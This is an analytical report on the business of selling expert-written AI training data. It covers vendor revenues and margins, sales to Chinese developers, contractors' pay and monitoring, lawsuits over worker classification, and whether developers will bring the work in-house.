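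Gross revenue is the right figure for estimating what developers spend, though, because Mercor's share alone would leave out most of the cost of the labour. A developer's bill is $1,500 whether the lawyer keeps $1,000 of it or $500. About 91% of Mercor's revenue came from developers of large general-purpose models, so they paid it about $559 million in six months.

Adding up the gross revenue of several vendors can count the same money twice. When Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 engineers, a developer's payment to Scale could appear in Scale's revenue and again in Mercor's once Scale paid Mercor. The Chinese order above would count as 8 million yuan, with 5 million at the main contractor and 3 million at the subcontractor, although the developer paid only 5 million. Zhu and Kang's comparison of data and computing costs uses vendors' revenue, so it may count some spending twice.

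Selling the same data more than once is the easiest way for a vendor to raise its margin. Suppose a vendor pays contractors $1,000 for a task and could sell it to one developer for exclusive use for $1,500. Vendors charge four to five times as much for exclusive use as for a shared copy, so a shared copy would sell for about $350. The vendor would lose money with two buyers and make a small profit with three. With eight, it would take in $2,800 and have a margin of 64%. After the third sale, nearly everything it receives is profit, so it has a strong reason to look for customers outside the small group of leading American developers.

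### Chinese vendors and Chinese buyers

Investment in Chinese data companies began to rise sharply six months to a year after the American boom. In September 2026 UniPat, less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Alibaba was said to be leading the round, with Tencent and Sequoia China taking part. UniPat's founder, Li Kuan, had trained models and prepared training data at Alibaba's Qwen group, though one report described him as an intern.

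UniPat presents itself as a research company. According to 硅星人Pro, its ExpertEval project turns the judgement of doctors, lawyers and finance specialists into 3,213 cases with about 22 grading criteria each, and its SaaS-Bench project has models carry out 106 tasks in 23 business applications. Copula Lab, a rival founded by former MiniMax employees, is developing long financial tasks in Chinese. Another rival, Zhineng Zhishi (智能知识), uses one program to find experts and a second to assign and review their work. Humanlaya buys the records of bankrupt companies.

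The market they sell to is still small. Huxiu estimates that Chinese developers budget 1 billion to 2 billion yuan a year (roughly $150 million to $300 million) for advanced data. UniPat's proposed valuation is more than eight times the upper figure. Investors are betting that spending will grow quickly in 2027 and that UniPat will win a large share of it.

It is unclear how much of the demand is for experts. Jinyan Su, a researcher who works on post-training, argues in the same article that a few leading companies employ real experts, but that nearly all of the small ones sell synthetic data that a person has only briefly checked. Some founders admitted at industry meetings that they had no special technology and were trying the business for six months while budgets were high. Several people in the trade thought the most important asset was knowing someone with a purchasing budget. According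 to 硅星人Pro, some suppliers had promised shares to people who could influence a developer's choice of supplier.

Vendors can also create demand for their own training data by publishing a benchmark that most models fail, then selling data that raises the score. Su says the low scores sometimes come from verifiers that reject correct answers, or from unrelated tasks joined together to make a long one. American vendors have a similar conflict of interest, because they publish benchmarks that developers may use to judge the data they sell. Surge maintained eight public benchmarks in August 2026, and Mercor publishes several.

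Chinese developers differ in how much data they buy. People in the trade told 硅星人Pro that DeepSeek had created a data purchasing job, that MiniMax had only recently organised its buying, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had all increased their orders in 2026. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, reportedly buys little from outside. Some purchases are hard to justify on quality alone. One purchasing manager told Huxiu that companies had approved large budgets for chips and data at the start of the year, could not get enough advanced chips, and saw no harm in spending the data money.

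Some developers make their own data. According to bayesiansapien's (2026) summary of Nathan Lambert's notes on Chinese developers, those developers found the data industry's quality fairly poor and often preferred to build environments themselves, and their researchers spent a good deal of their own time on this.

Chinese developers also buy from American data vendors. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with them. Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door* traces the figure to two entrepreneurs in the industry, who heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure is therefore second-hand, and the entrepreneurs may benefit if the market seems large. It covers all kinds of data labelling, and nobody has published a separate figure for environments.

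Forbes's $500 million is well above Huxiu's estimate of the entire Chinese budget for advanced data. Huxiu may have left out purchases abroad, or Forbes's figure may include simpler work. Divided equally, the $500 million comes to $83 million for each developer, about a twelfth of Hovde's estimate for a leading American developer.

Known sales by individual vendors account for only part of the $500 million a year. Mercor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers, and at its June revenue rate that share would be $40 million a year. AfterQuery has at least $50 million a year in recurring revenue from China. The remaining $410 million would have to come from Surge, Turing and others, whose Chinese sales are unknown.

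There is stronger evidence that such sales happen than of how large they are. In November 2026 ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, linked nine American vendors to work for Chinese developers. It also reviewed data suggesting that Mercor had sold programming environments to Alibaba. EconoTimes adds that the evidence varied by company. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these did much to improve Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. If that is right, Moonshot buys more from outside than Chinese vendors think.

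Ready-made datasets save Chinese buyers months of experiments, because the tasks and rubrics already reflect what American developers have learned to ask for. They also let vendors resell work they have already paid for. In August, sales teams from American vendors met Chinese developers at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. Tencent brought a list of the data it wanted in finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI. Scale AI is an exception, having turned down a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds.

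US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but don't cover these datasets. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that the government could use existing law to stop these dataset sales. Sean Cai, a data consultant quoted by Roko's Basilisk, objects that a ban would hurt American open-source developers, because only the two or three richest companies could afford to build their own networks of experts. A ban would make shared datasets more expensive, since the same cost would fall on fewer buyers. Chinese regulators have also discussed limiting exports of training data.

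## The people who write and grade the data

The people who make labelled data earn very different amounts. Some are lawyers and doctors who can earn well over $100 an hour. Others have tagged video clips for $16 an hour, and annotators in Kenya have read violent text for $2 an hour or less. Many work as contractors, with no guarantee that a project will last the week.

### Who does the work

The early annotators in poorer countries such as Kenya, the Philippines and India labelled images, and some also read disturbing material so that developers could train filters to recognise it. Kenyans still do such work. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) describes underpaid people working for large technology companies. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Kenyans also moderate online content and do the human work behind sex chatbots. Some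 have formed a Data Labelers Association to fight for better treatment.

Vendors also hire generalists in rich countries, who write or speak well but need no special qualification. They rate chatbots' answers, caption videos and record conversations. One aspiring screenwriter recorded himself asking a chatbot for a fitness plan while pots clanged in the kitchen. A former online tutor who had lost that job to a chatbot marked to the millisecond when people in audio clips started and stopped speaking.

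Specialists are the newest group. Fortune (2025) describes how Scale AI gradually added better-paid contractors with doctorates or nursing degrees. Vendors now look for chefs, archivists and private investigators as well as lawyers and programmers, and one advertisement was for an expert in the humour of North American teenagers. Meanwhile, generalists have lost work. According to Business Insider, xAI cut more than 500 data labellers in September 2025 as it moved towards specialists, and Scale cut a team of generalists a month later.

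Many specialists take the work because they can't find enough in their own field. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, writers short of work, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who want extra income.

### What they earn

Advertised rates are easier to find than records of what people received. The rates below for lawyers and physicists come from listings that PYMNTS described in October 2026. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) gives the range for Outlier, Scale's platform for language-model work, which a former worker says the company promised. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gave the company's average on a podcast. TIME magazine reported the Kenyan figure in January 2023, for people who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through the outsourcing company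 Sama.

| Workers | Hourly rate | Date | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators at Sama in Kenya | $1.32 to $2 | Reported January 2023 | Received |
| Generalists on Outlier | $25 to $40 | Lawsuit of December 2024 | Advertised |
| Generalists tagging videos for Mercor | $21, then $16 | November 2025 | Project rate |
| All Mercor contractors | $95 on average | September 2025 | Company's claim |
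| Specialists in condensed-matter physics | $170 | October 2026 | Advertised |
| Civil rights lawyers | $400 | October 2026 | Advertised |

Foody said that rivals such as Scale and Surge paid about $30 an hour. He was competing with them for workers, and his average covers a wide range of pay within Mercor. Pay can also differ greatly across the trade. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a radiologist who made about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

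A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high income either. Mercor paid its contractors $409 million in the first half of 2026 and has said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. That comes to roughly $520 a week each:

$409 million / (26 weeks × 30,000 people) = $524

At $100 an hour, Mercor's contractors would be working just over five hours a week on average. That average combines people who finish a single task with people who work most of the week, and it would be lower if the workforce had grown beyond 30,000. Some contractors earn far more than average, and one playwright was making $10,000 a month from such projects.

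### Getting a project and keeping it

Mercor automates much of its hiring. According to Contrary Research, every applicant has a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent about their résumé and skills. Applicants can retake it up to three times, and some roles also require written exercises, such as analysing a model's answer with a rubric. An extra interview costs Mercor almost nothing, so it has little reason to limit the number. One writer, under the pseudonym Katya, applied for dozens of jobs and got three.

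New contractors pass a background check, install monitoring software and join a chat channel for a code-named project, where managers refer to the developer only as "the client". Their contracts forbid them to identify the client, even to colleagues, or to describe the work in detail. The secrecy protects a developer's plans, but makes it hard for workers to prove their experience to another vendor and ask for more money. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, thinks developers benefit from the secrecy because it keeps pay down.

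On Mercor projects, a program called Insightful tracks working time to the second, and the company can deduct minutes that the program classes as unproductive. Managers also set a target time for each task. Workers who exceed it risk losing their place, so some switch the tracker off and finish without pay. For example, if a task has a target of three and a half hours but takes five, a contractor on $45 an hour who switches the tracker off at the target receives $157.50, or $31.50 for each hour worked.

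Targets often tighten as a project goes on. A retail specialist whose job was to write requests that would make a model fail saw the time limit fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Nearly all of the more than 30 workers who spoke to a reporter in early 2026 described the same pattern of harder tasks, shorter limits and lower pay.

Many interruptions happen because developers test one batch of data before ordering more. Chemists who have finished a batch, for example, have to wait for the test results. The developer may then want harder questions, only organic chemistry, or nothing more. If the new tasks take longer than the vendor allowed for in its price, the vendor has to accept less profit, cut pay or make people work faster.

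Vendors pass nearly all of this uncertainty on to their contractors. Fowler, a screenwriter whose account appears in Longreads (2026), won and lost places on seven projects at four platforms between February and April 2026. Workers on Surge's platform, Data Annotation, often learn they have lost their place only when they log in and find no tasks.

Mercor told Fowler that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible, and other companies gave similar answers. Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg has also said that projects can pause or end at any time as customers' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. Her description of the contract is fair, but it doesn't address the complaint that managers demand long hours and instant replies from workers without guaranteeing them continued work.

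### From Musen to Nova

The best-known dispute over pay concerns Musen, a project on which about 5,000 people tagged videos from Meta's platforms. VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports that they had expected it to run until December 2025. In early November Mercor ended the project, citing a change in scope, and invited them to do the same work on a new project, Nova, for $16 an hour instead of $21.

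Mercor had also closed most of the chat channels and blocked direct messages, so thousands of people were asking in the same two channels whether they had to repeat their tests. In *Short Changed*, Wilkins describes the move as scrapping thousands of contracts to restart the work at much lower pay. A contractor told Business Insider that Mercor had also replaced an earlier project with a similar one that paid $10 an hour less.

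The new rate was below California's minimum wage, which was $16.50 at the time but doesn't apply to independent contractors. A supervisor told workers that Mercor would not recruit for Nova in states with a minimum wage above $16, but that people already on the project in those states could continue.

### The lawsuits

The main question in the American lawsuits is whether these people are really independent contractors. Companies must pay minimum wage, overtime and payroll taxes for employees, but not for contractors. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business doing that kind of work. A data vendor will find the second condition hard to prove because it sells labelled data.

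Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, brought the most advanced of these cases against Scale AI in December 2024. He alleged that Scale took screenshots of workers' computers, paid less when tasks ran over its time estimates and moved people to worse-paid projects without warning. Scale disputed the claims, then agreed to settle for $12.5 million while denying liability. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* reports that a San Francisco court has preliminarily approved the settlement. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026.

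The settlement is small for Scale, about 1.4% of its 2024 revenue. If 10,000 people shared it equally, each would receive $1,250 before lawyers' fees. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, sees the settlement as a sign that vendors would struggle to win at trial. That may be true, but no court had to decide whether Scale's workers were employees, so other vendors can still argue that theirs are not.

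Scale has faced other suits too. Some Outlier workers said the company had them write prompts about violence and abuse without enough psychological support. Gazetteer SF, a local news site, reports that the Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale on 9 May 2025, the same day former employee Chloe Agape sued the company for wage theft.

The law firm behind one of the Scale cases also sued Surge. Dzieza explains in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* that this complaint adds a claim for unpaid time, because workers must complete a lot of training and testing before starting a project.

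Mercor now faces the most suits. Workers filed three class actions against it over contractor status in the six months to early 2026. In one, a man says he accepted a project without knowing that he would have to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and that he risked losing access to the platform if he refused. Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, reports a further case, filed in a federal court in Texas on 8 May, in which a plaintiff named White alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid paying payroll taxes and benefits.

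Employers in the United States usually pay payroll taxes of 7.65% of wages. If all of Mercor's contractors were American employees, the tax on $409 million would be about $31 million for the half-year. Overtime and pay for time spent waiting or training could add much more. Mercor would have to absorb these costs or charge developers more.

Other contractors are suing over a March 2026 data breach at Mercor that they say exposed sensitive personal information, according to HR Dive. Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, counted at least seven class actions within weeks. Workers have more to lose from such a breach than ordinary customers do, because Mercor requires video interviews and background checks.

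In Kenya, the leading cases concern content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social networks. Sama employed people to do this work for Meta and to label data for AI. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that former moderators could sue Meta in Kenyan courts, although the company has no office there. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are still seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative. A final ruling in their favour could make it riskier for developers to treat working conditions as solely the outsourcing company's responsibility.

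### Opportunity or trap

The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) calls the trade a bonanza and bleak, and workers' accounts support both descriptions. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist, lost his job in 2024 after more than 20 years and could not find another. He now spends 20 to 30 hours a week criticising AI-written news articles. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) reports that he finds the work challenging and thinks it has improved his own writing, though he worries that AI will cost more people their jobs.

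How hard unpredictable work is on a worker depends largely on whether they have other income. A hospital doctor who writes rubrics on Sunday evenings can ignore a cancelled project, and Valdes-Dapena has retirement savings. A screenwriter with a child and no other income described working late into the evening whenever tasks appeared, because other people would take them if she waited. Katya eventually applied for a job in a coffee shop, where she would know her hours a week ahead.

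Surveys have not settled which experience is more typical. The most substantial study of American workers is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet branch of the Communications Workers of America, a union, and TechEquity, a campaign group. It documents low wages, unpaid training, time spent waiting for tasks and a lack of mental health protection, but finds that workers value the flexibility. Both organisations campaign for better conditions, and people with grievances may be more willing to take part. The reporter's interviews with more than 30 workers have the same weakness. Vendors have better evidence because their software records who worked, for how long and for what pay. They have little reason to publish it.

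Workers also disagree about whether they are helping to replace themselves. According to Futurism, Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, told the Wall Street Journal she jokes about training AI to take her job. Others took up the work after AI had replaced them in their previous jobs. One television writer lost a regular job drafting episodes and later learned that the production company was using ChatGPT instead.

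The data work can disappear in the same way. By late 2025, a linguist who had been writing three or four rubrics a week could barely manage one, because the model could answer questions about even obscure theories and languages. The project ended, and five months later he had found nothing else.

Refusing the work would not have protected him, because the vendor could have hired another linguist. People who refuse lose the income and change almost nothing about the model. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, thinks vendors could use this to play workers in a profession against each other, with each selling their knowledge before someone else undercuts them. He suggests that organisations similar to unions could own and sell the data collectively. *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026), published in the Cairo Review of Global Affairs, argues that multinational companies should be responsible for protecting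 data workers worldwide. Collective bargaining would be difficult for people who don't know who the customer is and can't discuss their work, and a vendor could move simple tasks to another country.

### How conditions affect the labels

Hurried work produces worse labels, and vendors can't easily detect it. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, two contractors comparing answers agreed 72.6% of the time. Suppose one of them is short of time and simply guesses on a fifth of the comparisons. Their agreement would fall to about 68%:

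0.8 × 72.6% + 0.2 × 50% = 68.1%

A vendor would need around 400 shared comparisons to distinguish a drop that small from chance. Many contractors will leave the project before completing that many.

Pressure also leads some workers to use chatbots. The retail specialist whose time limit fell to three and a half hours turned off the tracking software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a request they couldn't answer. She then had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

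Vendors forbid contractors from using AI models to do this work because they are selling human judgement, and a developer could get a model's output directly for far less. Contractors who secretly use ChatGPT to judge ChatGPT's answers also train the model to repeat its existing preferences, including its mistakes. Developers sometimes train on synthetic data deliberately, but then they know where it came from and can check it accordingly.

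Comparing contractors' answers will not reveal which of them are cheating by using a chatbot. Two contractors who put the same question to the same chatbot will usually get the same verdict, so they will agree more often than two honest experts would. A quality check based on agreement would rate them as the most reliable people on the project. Test questions with known answers work better, provided the chatbot gets some of them wrong.

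Thousands of contractors help improve OpenAI's models. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Internal rules for ChatGPT projects ban ChatGPT, the writing tool Grammarly and programs that detect AI-written text, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026).

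The ban on detectors may exist because contractors could use them to check whether their copied answers would pass. It may also protect customers' privacy. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an earlier 2026 article, Cox used leaked documents to show that people read real ChatGPT users' prompts, some of which include sensitive personal information. A contractor who pasted such a prompt into an outside detector would be sharing it with another company.

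Dismissing people who cheat removes some bad labels, but workers still have an incentive to cheat as long as a vendor sets time limits that they can't meet honestly. A developer could require its vendors to pay for the time a task actually takes. Each task would cost more, but the developer would be more likely to get the expert judgement it ordered.

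## Whether developers will keep buying from outside vendors

A developer that wants more careful work from its experts could hire them directly. It would then set their pay and deadlines, keep its plans private and save the third of the price that a vendor such as Mercor takes. Vendors and their investors are betting that few developers will do this on a large scale.

Their main argument is that developers need many kinds of experts, each for a short time. GDPval, a test of professional work that OpenAI published in 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine industries, according to 硅星人Pro. A team that trains models told the same publication that 10,000 to 100,000 good items can bring a model to a fairly high standard in a narrow field. If each task takes ten hours to make, a developer that wants 10,000 tasks in contract law needs 100,000 hours of work. That would occupy about 220 lawyers full-time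 for three months, after which the developer may need accountants instead.

A vendor can start a project with lawyers it has already tested and later move them to another customer's project. It can also sell some tasks to several developers, which spreads the cost. Mercor estimates that leading developers have obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need, though as a vendor it benefits from a high estimate of future demand.

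Sceptics point out that most of the money comes from a handful of developers, which can bargain hard, switch suppliers or hire their own staff. The work may also shrink. Sacra's *RLHF Growth Threatens Scale's Future* argues that models are taking over repetitive labelling, including much of the work on preference data. That would leave people with expert review, safety testing and regulated fields, where a huge workforce gives a vendor little advantage.

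### What a developer would save

At $100 an hour for the lawyer, with the vendor keeping a third of the price, the developer pays $150 an hour. Suppose it employs the lawyer at the same pay for 1,800 hours a year, and that taxes, benefits and office costs add 30%. The lawyer then costs $234,000 a year, however much work there is. Dividing by the vendor's price gives the number of hours at which the two costs are equal:

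$234,000 / $150 = 1,560 hours

Employing the lawyer is cheaper only if the developer has work for at least 87% of those 1,800 hours. The vendor would charge $67,500 for a three-month project of 450 hours.

The developer could also hire the 220 lawyers directly as temporary contractors. It would save $50 an hour, or $5 million in total, but would have to find, test and manage them itself. The saving is about $22,500 per lawyer, which may be a fair price for having a vendor do that work on a single project. A developer with ten such projects a year would pay vendors $50 million for it, enough to run a large recruiting department of its own.

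Even so, the possible savings are small compared with these companies' budgets. Mercor had roughly $205 million left after paying its contractors in the first half of 2026. If developers of general-purpose models accounted for 91% of that, as they did of its revenue, together they paid Mercor about $187 million beyond what went to contractors. Anthropic alone spent $8.9 billion on computing in the same six months. Developers are therefore more likely to take the work in-house for secrecy or quality than to save money.

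### Scale AI after the Meta deal

Scale AI lost much of its business in June 2025 because of concerns about secrecy. Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory. Within days, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that several of Meta's competitors were pulling back from Scale (Ada Derana, *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal*, 2025).

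| Customer | Reported response in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | Planned to leave, having intended to spend about $200 million with Scale that year |
| OpenAI | Confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale |
| Microsoft | Was backing away |
| xAI | Was looking for a way out |

A developer's orders reveal a lot about its plans to the vendor. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products, so Meta's competitors feared that Meta could learn what they were working on. Wang is both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). Scale's finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, told CNBC (2025) that the company was still independent. Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, but that would not reassure a competitor worried about leaks.

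An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had begun winding down its work with Scale before the Meta deal because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). By then, Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. Google had also been looking for other suppliers for more than a year. The deal seems to have sped up departures that were already under way.

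Google was Scale's largest customer. It had spent about $150 million with the company in 2024, or 17% of Scale's reported revenue, and the contracts allowed it to leave quickly. In the week of the deal, Google held talks with several of Scale's rivals. Handshake's chief executive said demand had tripled overnight, and Labelbox's chief executive expected hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue from former Scale customers by the end of the year.

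Both had reason to exaggerate, but Mercor's annualised revenue did rise from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September. SiliconANGLE's *Investors offered to fund AI data startup Mercor at $10B valuation* (2025) suggests that customers leaving Scale may have contributed. The sceptics were right that buyers can switch quickly, but these buyers seem to have moved much of the work to other vendors, so the episode is weak evidence that developers will stop using vendors altogether.

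In July 2025, Scale cut 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Jason Droege, then its interim chief executive, blamed the cuts on hiring too quickly in the data business, according to OODAloop's *Scale AI to cut 14% of staff following Meta investment*. Scale's 2025 revenue still rose to just under $1 billion, from $870 million, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

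That growth is hard to interpret. A spokesperson had earlier told CNBC that 2024 revenue was close to $1 billion, which would mean revenue hardly grew in 2025. Some of the 2025 revenue also came from Meta under a multi-year service agreement, according to PulseAugur's *Scale AI pivots to AI reliability post-Meta deal*, an AI-written summary of the Forbes article.

Scale AI's *Scale's next era* (2026) says the company's data business grew strongly, had its best results in the second half of 2025 and became profitable. But Scale also builds AI applications for companies and governments, and revenue from these more than doubled in that half. If total revenue rose by at most $130 million, applications may account for most of the increase. In August and September 2025, Scale won two US Defense Department contracts worth $199 million together, about what Google had planned to pay it for the year,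 although Scale may receive the money over a longer period.

Scale has since put applications first. In July 2026 it hired Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as CEO and expected applications to overtake data within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). In early December it cut dozens of jobs from the team that works with leading developers. A spokesperson said Scale was still investing in that business and was reorganising it to suit customers' changing needs.

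*Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) lists OpenAI and Google among the developers the team helps. If that is current, the two companies either returned to Scale or never completely left. In November 2025 CNBC found neither on Scale's website, although Cinelli said Scale still worked with all the major developers. Scale is much less important to these developers than it was, even if some still buy from it.

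### Mercor's plan to depend less on developers

Mercor gained from Scale's troubles but now has a similar weakness, since about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of general-purpose models. Mercor expects AI start-ups and large companies to bring in more revenue than these developers by 2028, and the developers' share to fall below a third by 2030, according to 茄子. Its fundraising material already lists three financial firms, Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi, as customers.

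Foody argues that more companies will want models of their own. A bank could start with an open model, have Mercor's experts test it on the bank's work, and then train it on the tasks it does badly. He says Mercor can use the same experts and methods for banks as for developers. He also says that Mercor learns, by working inside companies, which tasks developers' models still need training on.

The plan requires revenue from other customers to grow very quickly. Mercor expects annualised revenue of $2.8 billion at the end of 2026. If developers still account for 91% of it, they will be paying $2.55 billion a year and all other customers about $250 million. The table shows how much other customers would have to pay by 2030 for developers' share to fall to a third.

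| Developers' payments in 2030 | Payments from other customers | Increase from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much, $1.3 billion | $2.5 billion | 10 times |
| The same, $2.55 billion | $5.1 billion | 20 times |
| Twice as much, $5.1 billion | $10.2 billion | 40 times |

In the middle case, payments from other customers would have to more than double every year for four years. The share alone is a poor measure of success because, as the top row shows, Mercor would come closer to its target if developers took half their business elsewhere.

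Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor is also looking for customers in China and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027. This could make its American customers uneasy, much as Meta's stake in Scale worried Google. Founders of two competitors, micro1 and Scale, have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese companies. Foody denies that Mercor is helping these companies copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. His critics would benefit if OpenAI and Anthropic moved their orders elsewhere, but a developer could independently decide that Mercor's sales to China are a reason to leave.

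### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack, in which intruders reach a company through its suppliers' software or services. 硅星人Pro reports that four terabytes of data leaked. At least seven class actions, described earlier, were filed within weeks over contractors' personal information. Developers worry more about what a vendor's files show about their unreleased models, since projects come with detailed instructions and examples of what a model gets wrong.

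Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July, according to 茄子, who cites Wired. According to the headline of *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), Mercor lost Meta's business because of the breach.

Meta had probably been a large customer. About 5,000 people worked on Musen, the video-tagging project that Mercor ended in November 2025. If each worked 20 hours a week at $21 an hour, Mercor paid them $2.1 million a week. At Mercor's 2025 gross margin of 27%, Meta would have paid about $2.9 million a week, or $150 million a year. That is a third of Mercor's annualised revenue in September 2025. Meta was ordering this work months after buying almost half of Scale, which suggests that owning part of one vendor does not remove the need for others.

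Mercor kept growing after it lost Meta. Its annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June, three months after the attack, and investors then doubled its valuation. Other developers evidently thought the work was worth the risk, or had orders under way that they could not easily move. Mercor might find it much harder to survive a second breach, or the loss of two large customers at once.

### Developers that do the work themselves

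Foody said in June 2025 that many developers wanted to employ labellers directly to keep their data secure. Mercor also sold technology for recruiting labellers, so it could profit whether developers hired their own or used a vendor. xAI already had a large in-house team and laid off more than 500 of its labellers that September.

Meta has gone furthest in bringing this work in-house. In May 2026, two months after the Mercor breach, it announced an organisation in which about 3,000 of its engineers would make tasks and environments full-time, though there is no evidence that the breach prompted this. Software is also the easiest field to bring in-house, because AI developers already employ thousands of programmers who can do this work all year, but don't employ tax lawyers or nurses in such numbers.

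Collecting data from employees causes its own problems. Meta also had a programme that collected training data from its staff, but paused it in June 2026 after employees objected and private staff chats leaked, according to IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026). Meta's employees were there to do other work, unlike a vendor's contractors, whose job is to make data.

Some Chinese developers do much of the work in-house. People familiar with DeepSeek told 硅星人Pro that 90% of DeepSeek's researchers work on data in some way. At some developers, researchers label data while they wait for chips.

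Pay and promotion, however, can lead a company to buy data from outside even when it has the skill to make its own. An industry insider told Huxiu that ByteDance's video team set better standards for its data than almost any competitor because senior people did the work themselves. In the insider's view, someone paid 100,000 yuan a month (about $15,000) does this work better than someone paid 30,000. But nobody at the big Chinese companies wanted to lead the same effort for language models, because promotion there depended on published papers and new model designs.

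ByteDance has since merged its purchasing and quality-control teams into one department. Tencent put its chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, in charge of its AI data department. Both companies also increased their orders from outside vendors in 2026, so stronger internal teams have not yet meant less work for vendors. 硅星人Pro describes a common arrangement in which vendors find the experts and tasks, and the developer does the final quality checks.

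### How buyers test what vendors deliver

Those checks determine whether a bad vendor can stay in business. The best test is the ablation described earlier, which compares copies of a model trained with and without a vendor's data. A developer with ten vendors can train one copy on all the data and ten more that each leave out one vendor's data. If leaving out a vendor's data doesn't change the score, the developer has little reason to order from that vendor again.

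One researcher described to 硅星人Pro how a team divides a model's work into more than 20 basic abilities and 80 or 90 areas of use. The team adds data for one ability or area at a time, changes the proportions, and runs experiments to see which abilities have improved.

Such tests are expensive. The RL stage of MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of computing, so eleven runs of that size would cost $5.5 million. If each of the ten vendors had an order worth 5 million yuan ($740,000), the test would cost about three quarters as much as the data. Small gains also require a large test set. To distinguish a gain of one percentage point from chance when a model passes about 27% of tasks, a developer needs roughly 16,000 test tasks if it treats the two scores as independent:

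2 × 0.27 × 0.73 / 0.005² = 15,768

One point equals two standard errors when the standard error is 0.005. Mercor's test on the Qwen model used 480 tasks, which was enough only because the gain was 11 points. Developers can reduce the number of tasks they need by comparing the two copies task by task, but chance differences between two training runs increase it again. Many buyers therefore look through a sample by eye or train a very small model on it, according to Huxiu. But a small model may benefit from data that a large one no longer needs.

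In China, buyers began testing data more seriously in 2026, once they started to ask what each purchase had achieved. They found data so poor that they blacklisted suppliers. In the 5 million yuan order described earlier, for example, layers of subcontractors passed the work down to students, and scripts produced most of the data.

Other vendors sold synthetic data under experts' names. Jinyan Su, the post-training researcher, describes small firms that produced records of browser and computer use by running models on free personal accounts, which cost them almost nothing. Developers who bought these records paid for human judgement but got a model's output, which they could have produced themselves. This is a strong argument for the sceptics.

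But blacklisting also helps honest vendors, because it removes competitors who undercut them. A developer may do the work itself if it finds that most of its suppliers cheat, but if it finds a few good ones, it can give them larger orders. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were buying more that year, so the scandals had not turned them against vendors in general.

A model's score cannot reveal every fault in a task, so people also have to examine the tasks, which takes a lot of labour. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. At least six engineers examined each problem. If each spent an hour on it at $100 an hour, the audit cost at least $600 a problem, about as much as many vendors charge for a new task.

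The audit result means that a developer can't save much by buying cheap tasks and checking them thoroughly. The developer has to either find a supplier whose work it can trust after checking a sample, or employ people who make the tasks properly. The audited problems came from public code, so the result does not show that vendors do poor work.

### Evidence that would favour each side

So far, developers have easily dropped individual vendors but kept buying from others. The most likely change is that they will do more programming work themselves, since they can employ programmers all year, and keep using vendors for fields in which they need people for only a few months.

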